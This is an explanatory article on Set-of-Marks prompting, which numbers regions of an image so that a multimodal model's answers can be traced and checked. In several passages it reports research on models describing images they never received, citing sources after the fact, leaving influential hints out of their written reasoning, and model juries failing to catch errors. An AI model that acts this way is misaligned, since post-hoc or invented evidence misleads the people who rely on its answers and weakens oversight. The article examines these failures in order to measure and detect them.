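# Set-of-Marks prompting and whether a multimodal model's answers can be checked against the image

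## How numbered marks let an answer point to parts of an image

Set-of-Marks prompting is a technique for asking an AI model questions about an image. Software first divides the image into regions and draws a distinct label, usually a number, on each. The model then receives the marked image with the question, and its answer can refer to regions by number. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique, under the name "Set-of-Mark", for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. It involves no training. The researchers had no programming access to GPT-4V at the time, so they pasted marked images into the ChatGPT window. They wanted to help the model locate things, but the numbers also let a reader check an answer by looking at the regions it names and judging whether they support it.

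### Why an answer about an image is hard to check

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. In the usual design, which *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out mathematically, engineers start from a language model already trained on text and extend it to process images alongside words. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a visual token, which the language model processes together with the question. Yang and colleagues write the whole thing as a function:

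T_out = F(I, T_in)

Here I is the image, T_in the question and T_out the answer. The left-hand side contains only text. If the model replies that the second laptop is switched on, the reply doesn't give the laptop's position, so a reader who doubts it has to search the image for the laptop the model might have meant.

A detailed answer doesn't prove that the model used the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, visual questions from 20 categories without supplying the images. The models usually described the missing image anyway, down to number plates and expiry dates, with no sign of doubt. Read on its own, such an answer looks just like one about a real image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) studies a subtler case, in which the image is present but the model's answer comes from the wording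 of the question or from regularities in the dataset. This can't be detected from the output alone, so *Mirage Probes* compares a model's answers with and without the image.

Grounding means linking words in an answer to particular places in the image. A grounded answer gives the reader somewhere to look, but finding out whether the model relied on that place is a separate and harder problem.

### From a red circle to a set of numbers

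Researchers drew on images to steer models before they used numbered marks. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to find the object that a phrase describes. The method made one copy of the picture per candidate object, drew a red circle round a different candidate in each, and chose the copy with the best score. The standard alternative was to crop the picture to each candidate, but cropping removes the surroundings needed to interpret a phrase like "fourth dog from the right". An older method, Colorful Prompt Tuning, tinted the candidates in different colours and had a language model fill in the colour word.

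The survey *Visual Prompting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) places Set-of-Marks prompting in this line of visual markers. Yang and colleagues objected that earlier markers could pick out only one or a few objects and that a language model could not easily put them into words. They therefore required marks to be "speakable". A model can write "7" in a sentence but would struggle to write down a hand-drawn stroke.

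### Dividing the image into regions

The first step segments the image into K regions. Each region is a binary mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at every pixel in the region and a 0 everywhere else. Masks may overlap, which affects where the labels are placed later.

The masks normally come from a segmentation model, a vision model that traces the outlines of objects. Yang and colleagues used several with different strengths. MaskDINO supplied precise outlines, and SEEM could handle objects outside a fixed list of categories. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), from Meta, and its relative Semantic-SAM could outline parts of objects as well as whole ones. Their code release, *Set-of-Mark Visual Prompting for GPT-4V*, also lists Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. For some images, they used Grounding DINO to draw boxes around objects and SAM to turn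 each box into a mask. The user chooses how finely to divide the image and can run the tools automatically or select regions by hand.

How finely the image is divided determines what an answer can point to. With a coarse division, a whole game controller gets one number. In the sample picture that Yang and colleagues show, the division is finer and the four face buttons have separate numbers, but some controls have none. GPT-4V still described several of those unnumbered controls, so its reply mixes these ungrounded descriptions with grounded ones.

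Segmentation has improved since 2023. The first two versions of SAM outlined one object for each point, box or rough mask a user supplied. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask and a unique identity for every match in the picture. This is close to a ready-made set of marks, since the identities can serve as the numbers. SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, so Carion and colleagues pair it with a multimodal model for longer descriptions. Meta has since released SAM 3.1, which processes tracked objects together instead of in separate passes.

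Regions can also come from sources other than a general-purpose segmentation model. In *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) marked images of road traffic by projecting existing three-dimensional boxes from a driving dataset onto the camera picture. For simulated scenes, they took the objects directly from the simulator. On a scanned page, a layout parser, which finds paragraphs, tables and figures, can supply the regions.

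Marking the parts of a chart takes more work. *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) finds bars by their contours and colours. For a pie chart, it unrolls the circle into a flat strip, detects the borders between slices as edges running across the strip, and maps those edges back onto the circle. It then uses SAM to refine the resulting outlines. A line in a line chart has no natural parts, so *ChartLens* divides it into equal stretches along the horizontal axis and marks those.

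If the partition misses an object, that object gets no number and the model misses it too. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture with 36 markers to count, in which an outside detector that does not recognize the word "markers" finds only nine. The paper's system, SelfMark, drops the outside tool. The model predicts what to mark in each patch of the image, a small add-on network converts those predictions into visual features, and the model processes the features alongside the original image. Nothing is drawn on the picture itself. The marks are dots, paths, boxes and lines that help the model keep its place. A person can inspect them, but an answer cannot cite them by number.

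### Choosing and placing the marks

Yang and colleagues prefer to use numbers and letters as marks, which take up little space and which GPT-4V could recognise as it recognises other printed characters. They add boxes or outlines to show how far each region extends. In *Graph-of-Mark*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues describe boxes with numeric identifiers as the most common form. The right choice depends on the picture, because marks can be confused with its contents. Numbers are a poor choice for a sheet of arithmetic, as are letters for a screenshot of a document. Yang and colleagues left the automatic choice of mark type to future work.

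The position of each mark takes more care. The obvious rule is to put the label at the centre of its region. It fails when two regions share a centre, as a picture frame and the picture inside it do, and it fails for a crescent, whose centre lies outside the shape. Yang and colleagues use this procedure instead:

1. Compute the area of every region and sort the regions from smallest to largest.
2. Take them in that order. From each region, remove every pixel that a smaller region already covers.
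3. For each pixel that remains, compute the distance to the nearest pixel outside the remainder. This operation is a distance transform.
4. Put the mark at the pixel where that distance is greatest, which is the point deepest inside what is left of the region.

Suppose a photograph shows a square tablecloth, 100 pixels on a side, with a square tray, 20 pixels on a side, exactly in the middle. Both objects are centred at (50, 50), measured from the cloth's top-left corner, so placing each number at its object's centre would print one on top of the other. The procedure marks the tray first because its area is 400 pixels, compared with 10,000 for the cloth. The point farthest from the tray's edges is (50, 50), so mark 1 goes there.

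Removing the tray's 400 pixels from the cloth leaves a square frame 40 pixels wide. Halfway along one side of the frame, at (20, 50), the nearest edge is 20 pixels away. But near the corner, at about (23, 23), the outer edge of the cloth and the nearest corner of the tray are both about 23 pixels away, and no point in the frame is farther from its nearest edge. The software places mark 2 there, roughly 38 pixels from mark 1, though by symmetry it could use any of the other three corners.

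The order matters because if the cloth were marked first, its mark would go in the centre, and removing every pixel that the cloth covers would leave nothing of the tray to mark.

Removing pixels affects only where the label goes, because the procedure returns label positions and leaves the cloth's mask as the segmentation model drew it. If that mask extends under the tray, an answer that cites the cloth's number also points to the tray's pixels. Anyone who later highlights or deletes the cited region needs to know whether they are using the original mask or the one with pixels removed.

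Some regions are so small that a legible number would cover them. Yang and colleagues place the mark slightly off such a region and report that GPT-4V could still match the mark to the region. Wang and colleagues reuse this placement procedure for their traffic scenes. The procedure resolves overlaps between labels, but a badly placed mark can still lead a model to the wrong object.

### Asking the question and tracing the answer

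The model then receives the marked image with the question. In the notation above, only one term changes:

T_out = F(SoM(I), T_in)

SoM(I) is the image with its marks, and the question about it can be plain or interleaved. A plain prompt doesn't mention the marks. When asked what was in a marked photograph of a dessert table, GPT-4V listed a loaf or cake, a bowl of creamy fruit, some sliced fruit and the table surface, and still put the right number beside each. An interleaved prompt uses the marks as names, as in a follow-up question about the same photograph, "Can I put the fruits in 3 into 2?" The numbers let the person point to objects too, without needing a description such as "the plate behind the bowl". People can also draw their own marks or correct the automatic ones before they ask.

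What makes the answer traceable is a chain of one-to-one links. Each region r_k has exactly one mark m_k, and the answer attaches some text to that mark:

r_k ↔ m_k ↔ text_k

The software draws the marks, so it can keep a table of which number belongs to which mask. A program then searches the model's reply for numbers, looks each one up in the table, and highlights the pixels in the matching mask. The model never has to output a shape or a position.

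*Multimodal Maestro*, a software tool from the computer-vision company Roboflow, packages these steps. A copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms shows a short run in which the prompt asks for the dog, the reply places the dog at label 9, and a function extracts the masks that the reply mentions. The printed result, however, lists a mask under the key 6, not 9. The mismatch is probably a slip in the example, but it shows how the method can fail. The numbers in the picture and the table have to come from the same run. Otherwise the wrong region may be highlighted, and the reader will blame the model.

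The search for numbers has a trap of its own. Asked how long the loaf in region 1 takes to toast, GPT-4V gave a time of 2 to 5 minutes. A program that treats every numeral as a mark would highlight the bowl of fruit, which was region 2. It is safer to ask for the marks in a fixed place or format, as in this prompt:

> Every region in this photograph is numbered. What is the most unusual thing in the picture? Answer in one sentence. Then write "Regions:" and list the numbers of the regions you relied on.

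Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V nearly the same question, without the last two instructions, about a picture of a man ironing on top of a taxi. In the requested format, an answer using the numbers from GPT-4V's reply would read: "A man is ironing clothes on a board on top of a moving taxi. Regions: 8, 17, 19, 12, 2, 6, 11." The first three numbers mark parts of the man and the last three mark parts of the taxi, because the segmentation had split each of them into pieces. Region 12 is the ironing board. The iron, which best shows what the man is doing, has no number of its own, so the answer cannot point to it.

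Marks can also be used to check an existing answer, whether it came from a person or a model. Suri and colleagues give the model a marked chart with a question and its answer. In the prompt, they explain the task, include a few worked examples in text, and ask first whether the answer agrees with the chart, then which marked elements support it. This citation is post-hoc, meaning that the model chooses it after the answer is fixed. They consider this an advantage because the method works with any chart-reading system, but it also means that the citation cannot be a record of how that system reached its answer.

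### Box coordinates and quotations

The main alternative to a mark is a box given as coordinates. The model writes the positions of the box's left, top, right and bottom edges, usually on a scale from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image. In an image 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, the box [250, 400, 500, 600] spans pixels 400 to 800 horizontally and 360 to 540 vertically, measured from the top left corner.

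Two prompts from late 2026 show the usual instructions. *RAVEC* (2026) includes a prompt for annotating training data, which calls for a single tight region that contributes to the answer and forbids boxing the entire image or a broad half of it. The annotator already has the correct answer when it chooses the region, so these boxes are also post-hoc. The prompt in *Look Back, Think Ahead* (2026) calls for the regions needed for the next short step of reasoning, preferably as one to three tight boxes. The model can return an empty list if the step needs no further visual detail, or null if it cannot judge, and null is preferred to a large box. The prompts discourage large boxes because a box around the whole image always contains the evidence but doesn't help the reader find it, and the same would be true of a reply that listed every mark.

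To score a box, evaluators compare it with a reference region using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Identical regions score 1 and regions that do not touch score 0. Suri and colleagues count a bar or pie slice as found only if the IoU is at least 0.9, a strict threshold. If a bar is 40 pixels wide and the box is exactly the right size but 3 pixels too far to the right, the two share a width of 37 pixels and together cover 43, so the IoU is 0.86 and the box fails. On an image 1,600 pixels wide, an error of two steps on the 0 to 1000 scale shifts a box about that far.

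With marks, the model only has to choose the right number, and the accuracy of the outline depends on the segmentation tool. This was much of the original case for the method. Yang and colleagues argued that strings of coordinates fit badly with the way a language model produces text. Wang and colleagues add that text on the web seldom links pixel coordinates to parts of a picture, so a model trained on it has few examples to learn from. Datasets in their field, driving, had no shared convention for referring to objects. One dataset uses an identifier, a camera and the corners of the object's box, while another uses the letter "c" and the coordinates of the box's centre. If a model does badly on such questions, nobody can tell whether it misunderstood the scene or the notation. Wang and colleagues also considered plain descriptions ("the white van on the left") but found them ambiguous in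 crowded scenes.

Unfamiliarity with box coordinates is probably a weaker objection now, since they are a routine request in the two prompts from 2026. A box can also go anywhere, including on a detail the segmentation missed, such as the iron, and it leaves the image untouched, whereas every label hides a few pixels. But a box around a thin diagonal object includes a lot of background, and a person reading the raw answer cannot tell what [250, 400, 500, 600] refers to until software draws it.

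The other alternative is for the answer to quote any writing in the image that it relies on, such as the line "Total due 41.20" on a photographed receipt. The practice comes from text-only systems. Suri and colleagues recount that researchers trained language models to supply citations with their answers. A verbatim quotation is easy to check because a program can run text recognition on the image and search for the string, or a person can look for it. If the string isn't in the image, the citation is false. Numbers and boxes can't be checked this way because they always point to some part of the image.

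An answer can quote text in an image, but not the height of a bar or the look of a shadow on an X-ray. If it quotes a number that appears twice on a page, the reader has to guess which one it refers to. Marks in a chart, by contrast, tend to leave out text. Suri and colleagues mark bars, points and slices but not captions, labels or titles, so an answer that depends on the units printed beside an axis would need a quotation or an extra mark on the axis label.

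## What a cited mark can show about an answer

Suppose a bar chart shows how many umbrellas a shop sold in each month from March to October. Software has numbered the bars 1 to 8 from left to right. Mark 7 is on the September bar, which shows 120 umbrellas, and mark 8 is on the October bar, which shows 110. The other bars are all below 100. A reader asks the model which month had the highest sales and offers three choices, A for April, B for September and C for October. The model replies, "The answer is B, see mark 7."

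A reader could take this reply to make four separate claims:

1. The model used the number 7 for the bar that the software labelled 7.
2. That bar shows what the answer says it shows, in this case September's sales.
3. What the bar shows is enough to support the answer.
4. The answer depended on the bar, so the model would have been less likely to choose B if the bar had been missing or different.

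### What a person or a detector can check

A model can attach a number to the wrong region. If the label 7 marks the September bar but sits near the gap between it and the October bar, the model might write 7 to refer to October. A reader can't detect this error from the number alone. If the reply also names the bar, the reader can compare that name with the highlighted region.

A detector can make the same comparison automatically. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) do this in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* for small models that answer questions about videos and cite boxes as evidence. When a model's written reasoning includes a question about where an object is, they run Grounding DINO on the cited frame and count the citation as correct if the cited box and the detector's box have an IoU of at least 0.5. The models learned from boxes produced by a detector of the same family, so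 a match shows agreement with the training data but doesn't prove that the box is right.

Checking whether the bar shows September's sales is usually easy. A person can read the month beneath the bar and follow its top across to the axis, and a program with the chart's data can look up the figure.

The bar alone doesn't support the answer, though, because "most" is a comparison. A reader who sees only that September sold 120 umbrellas can't tell whether October sold more. Suri and colleagues want a citation to cover all the necessary evidence and leave out irrelevant parts of the chart, which here would mean citing all eight marks. That citation is complete but hardly narrows down where the reader has to look. A more useful reply might cite marks 7 and 8, the tallest bar and the next tallest, and let the reader glance at the rest.

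A detector can't judge whether evidence is enough, because that requires understanding the question. A second model might be able to, but its approval is weaker evidence than a person's. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, and the reference answer. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Security analyses are much harder to judge than bar charts, so the failure rate won't carry over, but the jury failed to flag most of the errors even though it had everything it needed.

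### Why dependence takes an experiment

Everything so far concerns the chart and the reply, apart from what the model meant by the number 7. Whether the answer depended on the bar is a question about the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources from contributive ones. A corroborative source supports a statement, and would support it equally well if any other model had made it. A contributive source caused the model to produce the statement. The paper applies the second term to training data, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply it to the material in a prompt.

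Two models could both reply "B, see mark 7" after reaching the answer in different ways. One compares the heights of the bars. The other ignores them, answers from a general association between September and rain, and then cites the bar above the word "September". A reader could tell the models apart only by changing the chart and running them again.

The distinction also matters when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model misreads October's 110 as 170 and answers C. Nothing in the chart supports that answer, so a search for corroborating evidence would find none. A contributive citation would point to mark 8, where the reader could find the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to want contributive citations.

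### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. A citation of mark 7 is plausible if a reader looks at the bar and finds the answer reasonable, and faithful if the model used the bar to reach that answer.

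They argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell how the model reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing citations with regions that human annotators chose has the same problem, since annotators mark what a person would use. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

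Explanations may help people work better without showing how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the explanations look more sensible beside correct answers, but the highlighting never reflects how the model decided.

They also expect every explanation to fall short of perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input. For the umbrella chart, researchers would measure how much the answer depended on bar 7.

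### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two measures of this kind. Both compare the model's confidence in its original answer before and after a change to the input:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Here x is the full input, r is the cited evidence, and x \ r is the input without that evidence. m(·)_j is the probability that the model gives to answer j, the one it chose on the full input. Comprehensiveness is how much this probability falls when the evidence is removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only the evidence is kept. The cited evidence does well when comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low.

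The umbrella chart might give these invented figures:

| What the model sees | Probability of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chart | 0.90 | |
| Bar 7 hidden | 0.30 | 0.60 (comprehensiveness) |
| Only bar 7 visible | 0.85 | 0.05 (sufficiency) |
| Bar 3 hidden | 0.86 | 0.04 (comparison) |

To hide bar 7, the experimenter has to cover a strip the full height of the plot. Blacking out only the bar's own pixels would leave a black bar of the same height, from which the model could still read the value. For the comparison, the experimenter has to cover an equal strip over bar 3.

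The comparison is necessary because any damage to an input can lower a model's confidence. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average comprehensiveness of 0.058 when they deleted words at random, 0.129 when they deleted the words with the highest attention weights, and 0.187 when they deleted words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates importance by repeatedly altering the input. Yet the attention weights matched the words that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 to 0.280. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it uses the same kind of alteration as the measure, but the results still show that the evidence people find more plausible can have less influence on the model.

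One bar can't show a reader that September was the best month, even though the sufficiency score in the table looks excellent. The model may choose B because September is the only bar left. Sufficiency in this sense describes the model's behaviour, so a person still has to judge whether the evidence justifies the answer.

A low comprehensiveness score is ambiguous too. If a table under the chart repeats the sales figures, the model can still answer B with full confidence after bar 7 is removed. It may have used the bar, the table or both. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which duplicated evidence violates. The test is still informative with a suitable comparison. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used a version of it to show that citations can pass a detector's check while the answers barely depend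 on them.

### Citations added after the answer

Research on text shows that a correct citation can misrepresent where an answer came from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents related to a question and gives them to a language model, which answers and cites them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The resulting citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that based its answer on the document.

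Post-hoc citations have this problem by design. To see whether it also occurs when a model writes an answer and its citations together, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite its sources. They took a short phrase from a cited answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

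Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a much lower rate when they repeated the test on a smaller model from the Qwen family. After subtracting how often the model cited the document with nothing added, they found that the added words led the model to cite it in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. The subtraction doesn't explain the drop, because the rate without the added words was zero for documents that the model had left uncited. They also counted all answers, but doing so would lower the earlier 57% only to about 36% to 40%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model and the prompt.

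In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. A reader who opened the cited passage would find wording from the answer in it. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since one now contained those words. The test shows that wording can change which passage the model cites, but it can't show where the answer came from. Three search agents built from the same Qwen model and trained to answer correctly had no better citations than the original.

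Although a mark has no wording of its own, a model can choose which one to cite by matching its answer to the labels in a chart. If its answer is already September, for example, it can find that word on the axis and cite the bar above it.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. A model's written reasoning can also override what it sees in the image. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, began the reasoning of ten models with one false statement about an image. On pictures of natural scenes that they could otherwise handle, the models recovered the right answer only half the time, although they were still attending to the image.

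An explanation written after the answer can be as faithful as one written before it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one object from each photograph, measured how far the answer probabilities shifted, and correlated the size of the shift with whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. Across eight models, the average correlation on one dataset was 0.303 for explanations written after the answer and 0.200 for reasoning written before it. On the other dataset, the figures were 0.264 and 0.129. A model that explains afterwards can work from its chosen answer, which may help it name the decisive object. But all of these correlations are modest, so neither kind of explanation reliably shows which objects affected the answer.

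### What numbered marks change

Citations in text can refer to documents that don't exist. Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT often invented titles and links. Numbered marks largely remove this problem because a program can reject any number that isn't in the image. In the umbrella chart, where the marks run from 1 to 8, the program would reject a 9 but accept a wrong number within that range.

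A cited number can also be right by luck. If one of K marks is correct and the model picks one at random, it will be right 1 time in K, or 12.5% of the time with eight marks. With two marks, it would be right half the time, so a citation score means little unless the reader knows how many marks there were. Citing more marks also improves the odds, since two different random guesses among eight include the right one 25% of the time.

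A run of correct citations soon rules out random guessing, but not shortcuts. The chance of guessing right on three such charts in a row is 1 in 512, but a model that reads the months on the axis and ignores the bar heights could still cite the bar that matches its answer every time.

The model can also cite only marked regions, and the evidence may be outside them, as with the unnumbered iron in the taxi picture or the units beside a chart's axis. No mark represents the model's memory either. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation, but it can do neither if the prompt requires a number. Adding an option such as "0: none of these regions" would at least let the model indicate that its answer didn't come from a marked region.

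The marks themselves may influence the answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera, and thickened the outline of one box. Some models changed their answers but almost never mentioned the outline in their reasoning. They mentioned hints in the text of the question more often. A heavy outline around bar 7 could likewise push a model towards answering September, and the reader would see only "The answer is B, see mark 7."

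## Tests of whether models name the right mark

A cited mark can count as evidence only if the model uses the right number for the region it means. Researchers can test this separately by describing an object, asking the model for its number and checking the reply against an answer key. Studies that compare a model's answers with and without marks show whether marks help the model, but not whether it names them correctly.

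### GPT-4V in 2023

Yang and colleagues could send GPT-4V only a limited number of images, so they kept their tests small. They took 100 images from each of four standard datasets and 71 from a fifth, a video dataset. They opened a new chat for each item so that earlier replies couldn't affect later ones.

One test used 177 objects from RefCOCOg, a dataset of photographs with phrases that each identify one object, such as "the laptop behind the beer bottle". In one condition, GPT-4V wrote the coordinates of a box around the object. In the other, the segmentation model MaskDINO outlined the objects, software numbered them, and GPT-4V gave the number of the one described. The researchers converted the chosen region into a box. In both conditions, an answer was correct if its box and the annotators' box had an IoU above 0.5. GPT-4V scored 25.7% with coordinates and 86.4% with marks.

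That threshold is lenient. A box of the right size passes even if it is shifted sideways by almost a third of its width, so GPT-4V's coordinates usually missed by far more than a few pixels.

A sample of 177 is large enough to establish a gap of 60 points but too small for close comparisons, because sampling error alone means that GPT-4V's true score with marks could be anywhere from about 81% to 91%. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-4V with marks is better than Grounding DINO, one of the specialist systems that Yang and colleagues say it beat. The two scores differ by only 0.3 points, and Grounding DINO's 86.1% comes from its own paper, which used the full validation set rather than the sample of 177.

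The supplied regions also make the comparison harder to interpret. With coordinates, GPT-4V had to work out which object the phrase meant and then draw a box around it, whereas with marks, MaskDINO had already outlined the objects. GPT-4V may often have known which laptop the phrase meant but put the box in the wrong place, and the 60-point gap doesn't distinguish that error from choosing the wrong laptop. The marked condition was at a disadvantage when MaskDINO missed objects. GPT-4V's score on a related measure rose when annotators' outlines replaced MaskDINO's.

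Two of the other tests ran in the opposite direction, from the number to the object. The researchers numbered regions that annotators had outlined in COCO and ADE20K, two collections of everyday scenes, and asked GPT-4V to pick each region's category from the dataset's own list. It was right 75.7% of the time on COCO and 63.4% on ADE20K. These scores show that GPT-4V could read a mark and recognise what was under it, but they don't measure whether it could find the right number for an object, which a model has to do when it cites evidence.

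The test closest to citation used captions from Flickr30K. GPT-4V received a caption with its noun phrases identified and had to give a region for each phrase. It chose correctly for 89.2% of 274 phrases. The captions were written by people and were true of the pictures, so GPT-4V never had to find support for a statement of its own.

Some of the errors in these scores come from the reference annotations. Yang and colleagues examined the failures that remained when annotators' outlines were used, and attributed most of them to ambiguous or incorrect annotations. For example, the annotators had outlined several people for the phrase "the legs of a person sitting on the couch".

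Yang and colleagues could not explain why the method worked so well. They suspected that GPT-4V's size mattered, and that its training data included figures and charts from scientific papers, which often have labelled parts.

### Open models that marks confused

Yang and colleagues also tried marks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and found that neither could interpret them well. Wan, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Region Guidance*, measured the problem while testing a different way of directing a model to part of an image. They used ViP-Bench, a set of 303 questions about image regions already shown by boxes. To test marks, they used SAM to turn each box into an outlined region, added a number, and reworded the question to refer to that number.

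LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on questions about how objects relate to one another fell from 50.5 to 34.3, and its score on tasks that required writing fell from 40.5 to 30.9. It improved by 3 points at recognising objects, which was enough to lift its overall score from 40.2 to 41.2. The larger LLaVA-1.6-34B lost 3 points overall, and ViP-LLaVA lost 6.8. ViP-LLaVA's developers had trained it on images with arrows, boxes and other drawn markers, but this evidently didn't teach it to use numbers.

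Marks lowered accuracy even in uncrowded pictures, so crowding can't be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues also used What'sUp, a set of photographs that each show just two household objects, such as a chair and a bowl, in one of four arrangements. LLaVA-1.6-34B matched 77.9% of single photographs to the right description with marks and 86.8% without them. On the hardest version, which requires all four arrangements of the same pair to be right, it scored 33.0% with marks and 54.0% without.

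Wan and colleagues suggest that these models read text in images too poorly to use numbered marks. On the text-reading questions in ViP-Bench, LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 28.7 and GPT-4V scored 48.5. But adding marks raised LLaVA-1.6-34B's score on those questions to 41.1 while lowering its score on relations from 45.6 to 31.1, so poor reading is at most part of the cause.

### Training models to connect numbers with objects

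In *List Items One by One*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024) divided the skill of using marks into three parts: reading the numbers, recognising the objects, and connecting each number with its object. They concluded that LLaVA-1.5 lacked the third. They mapped which parts of an image most influenced how the model processed a request to list the marked objects, and found that these included both the numbers and the objects. But for a picture of a bird with three marks, the model wrote an ordinary caption instead of a list. For a picture of a vase with seven marks, it produced a numbered list that ran past seven and placed the same vase on a table, a ledge, a fence and a railing.

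A likely reason is that LLaVA was trained on many images of objects and many containing text, but almost none in which a number stood for an object. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to spot images with number tags and ran it on two collections used to train LLaVA, each with more than half a million images. They checked the 2,000 likeliest candidates from each collection and found 12 tagged images in one and 86 in the other.

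Yan and colleagues addressed this by training models to describe every marked object in numerical order. A complete list makes the model connect every number with something, whereas an ordinary question about a photograph involves only one or two objects. They numbered the regions of COCO photographs and had GPT-4V write the descriptions. GPT-4V also made errors, sometimes giving a number to a distant object that was easier to describe. They reduced these errors by changing its instructions and showing it a few correct, human-written lists.

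Researchers tested this skill by giving models photographs with regions outlined by COCO's annotators and scoring the share of objects in each list that the model named correctly. After training on 10,000 lists, LLaVA-1.5 beat GPT-4V. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 lists made little difference, so the association seems to take little data to learn. The comparison favoured LLaVA-1.5 because it had practised on lists in the test's format, with COCO's category names, and GPT-4V had not.

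The training also improved LLaVA's answers to ordinary questions, and most of that improvement remained when the test images had no marks. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 68.2% to 69.6% without marks and scored 69.5% with them. Marks raised the trained model's score on three of four other benchmarks and lowered it on the fourth. Learning to list marked objects apparently taught the model more about objects in general, and the marks added little to its accuracy. They may still be worth drawing for readers who want to check the answer.

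A model also has to put the numbers into its answers. In *LLaVA-Grounding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this as it writes. In one training example, which uses the picture of a man ironing on a taxi, the answer puts mark 1 after "the man", mark 2 after "a clothing iron" and mark 3 after "a yellow taxi". The iron has its own number here because people rather than a segmentation model chose the regions.

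The training data came from about 150,000 conversations about COCO photographs. GPT-4 received the text of each conversation and a list of the objects that annotators had boxed, with their categories and positions. It then matched phrases in the conversation to those objects. It didn't see the photographs, so it had to tell one person from another by their coordinates.

LLaVA-Grounding can also locate objects without marks. After a phrase, it outputs a special token, and a separate segmentation module uses the model's internal features at that point to find the region. On Flickr30K captions, this method was right 83.6% of the time. The same model was less accurate when it chose among marks, reaching 77.9% at best, even though the marks were placed on the correct regions.

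Either method gives a reader something to check. In one example, LLaVA-Grounding described two small birds in a picture of a woman in a field and highlighted the woman's mouth as one of them. After the user said there were no small birds, the model's second description left them out.

### Agents that choose a button or a link

An agent is a system in which a model takes actions, such as clicking on a web page, to complete a task. When the buttons are marked, the model can give the label of the one to press. Errors are easy to detect because a wrong label leads to a click on the wrong thing.

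*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes SeeAct, an agent that works in two steps. GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car-rental site. The system then has to match that description to an element of the page. Pages in the test sets averaged about 500 to 600 elements.

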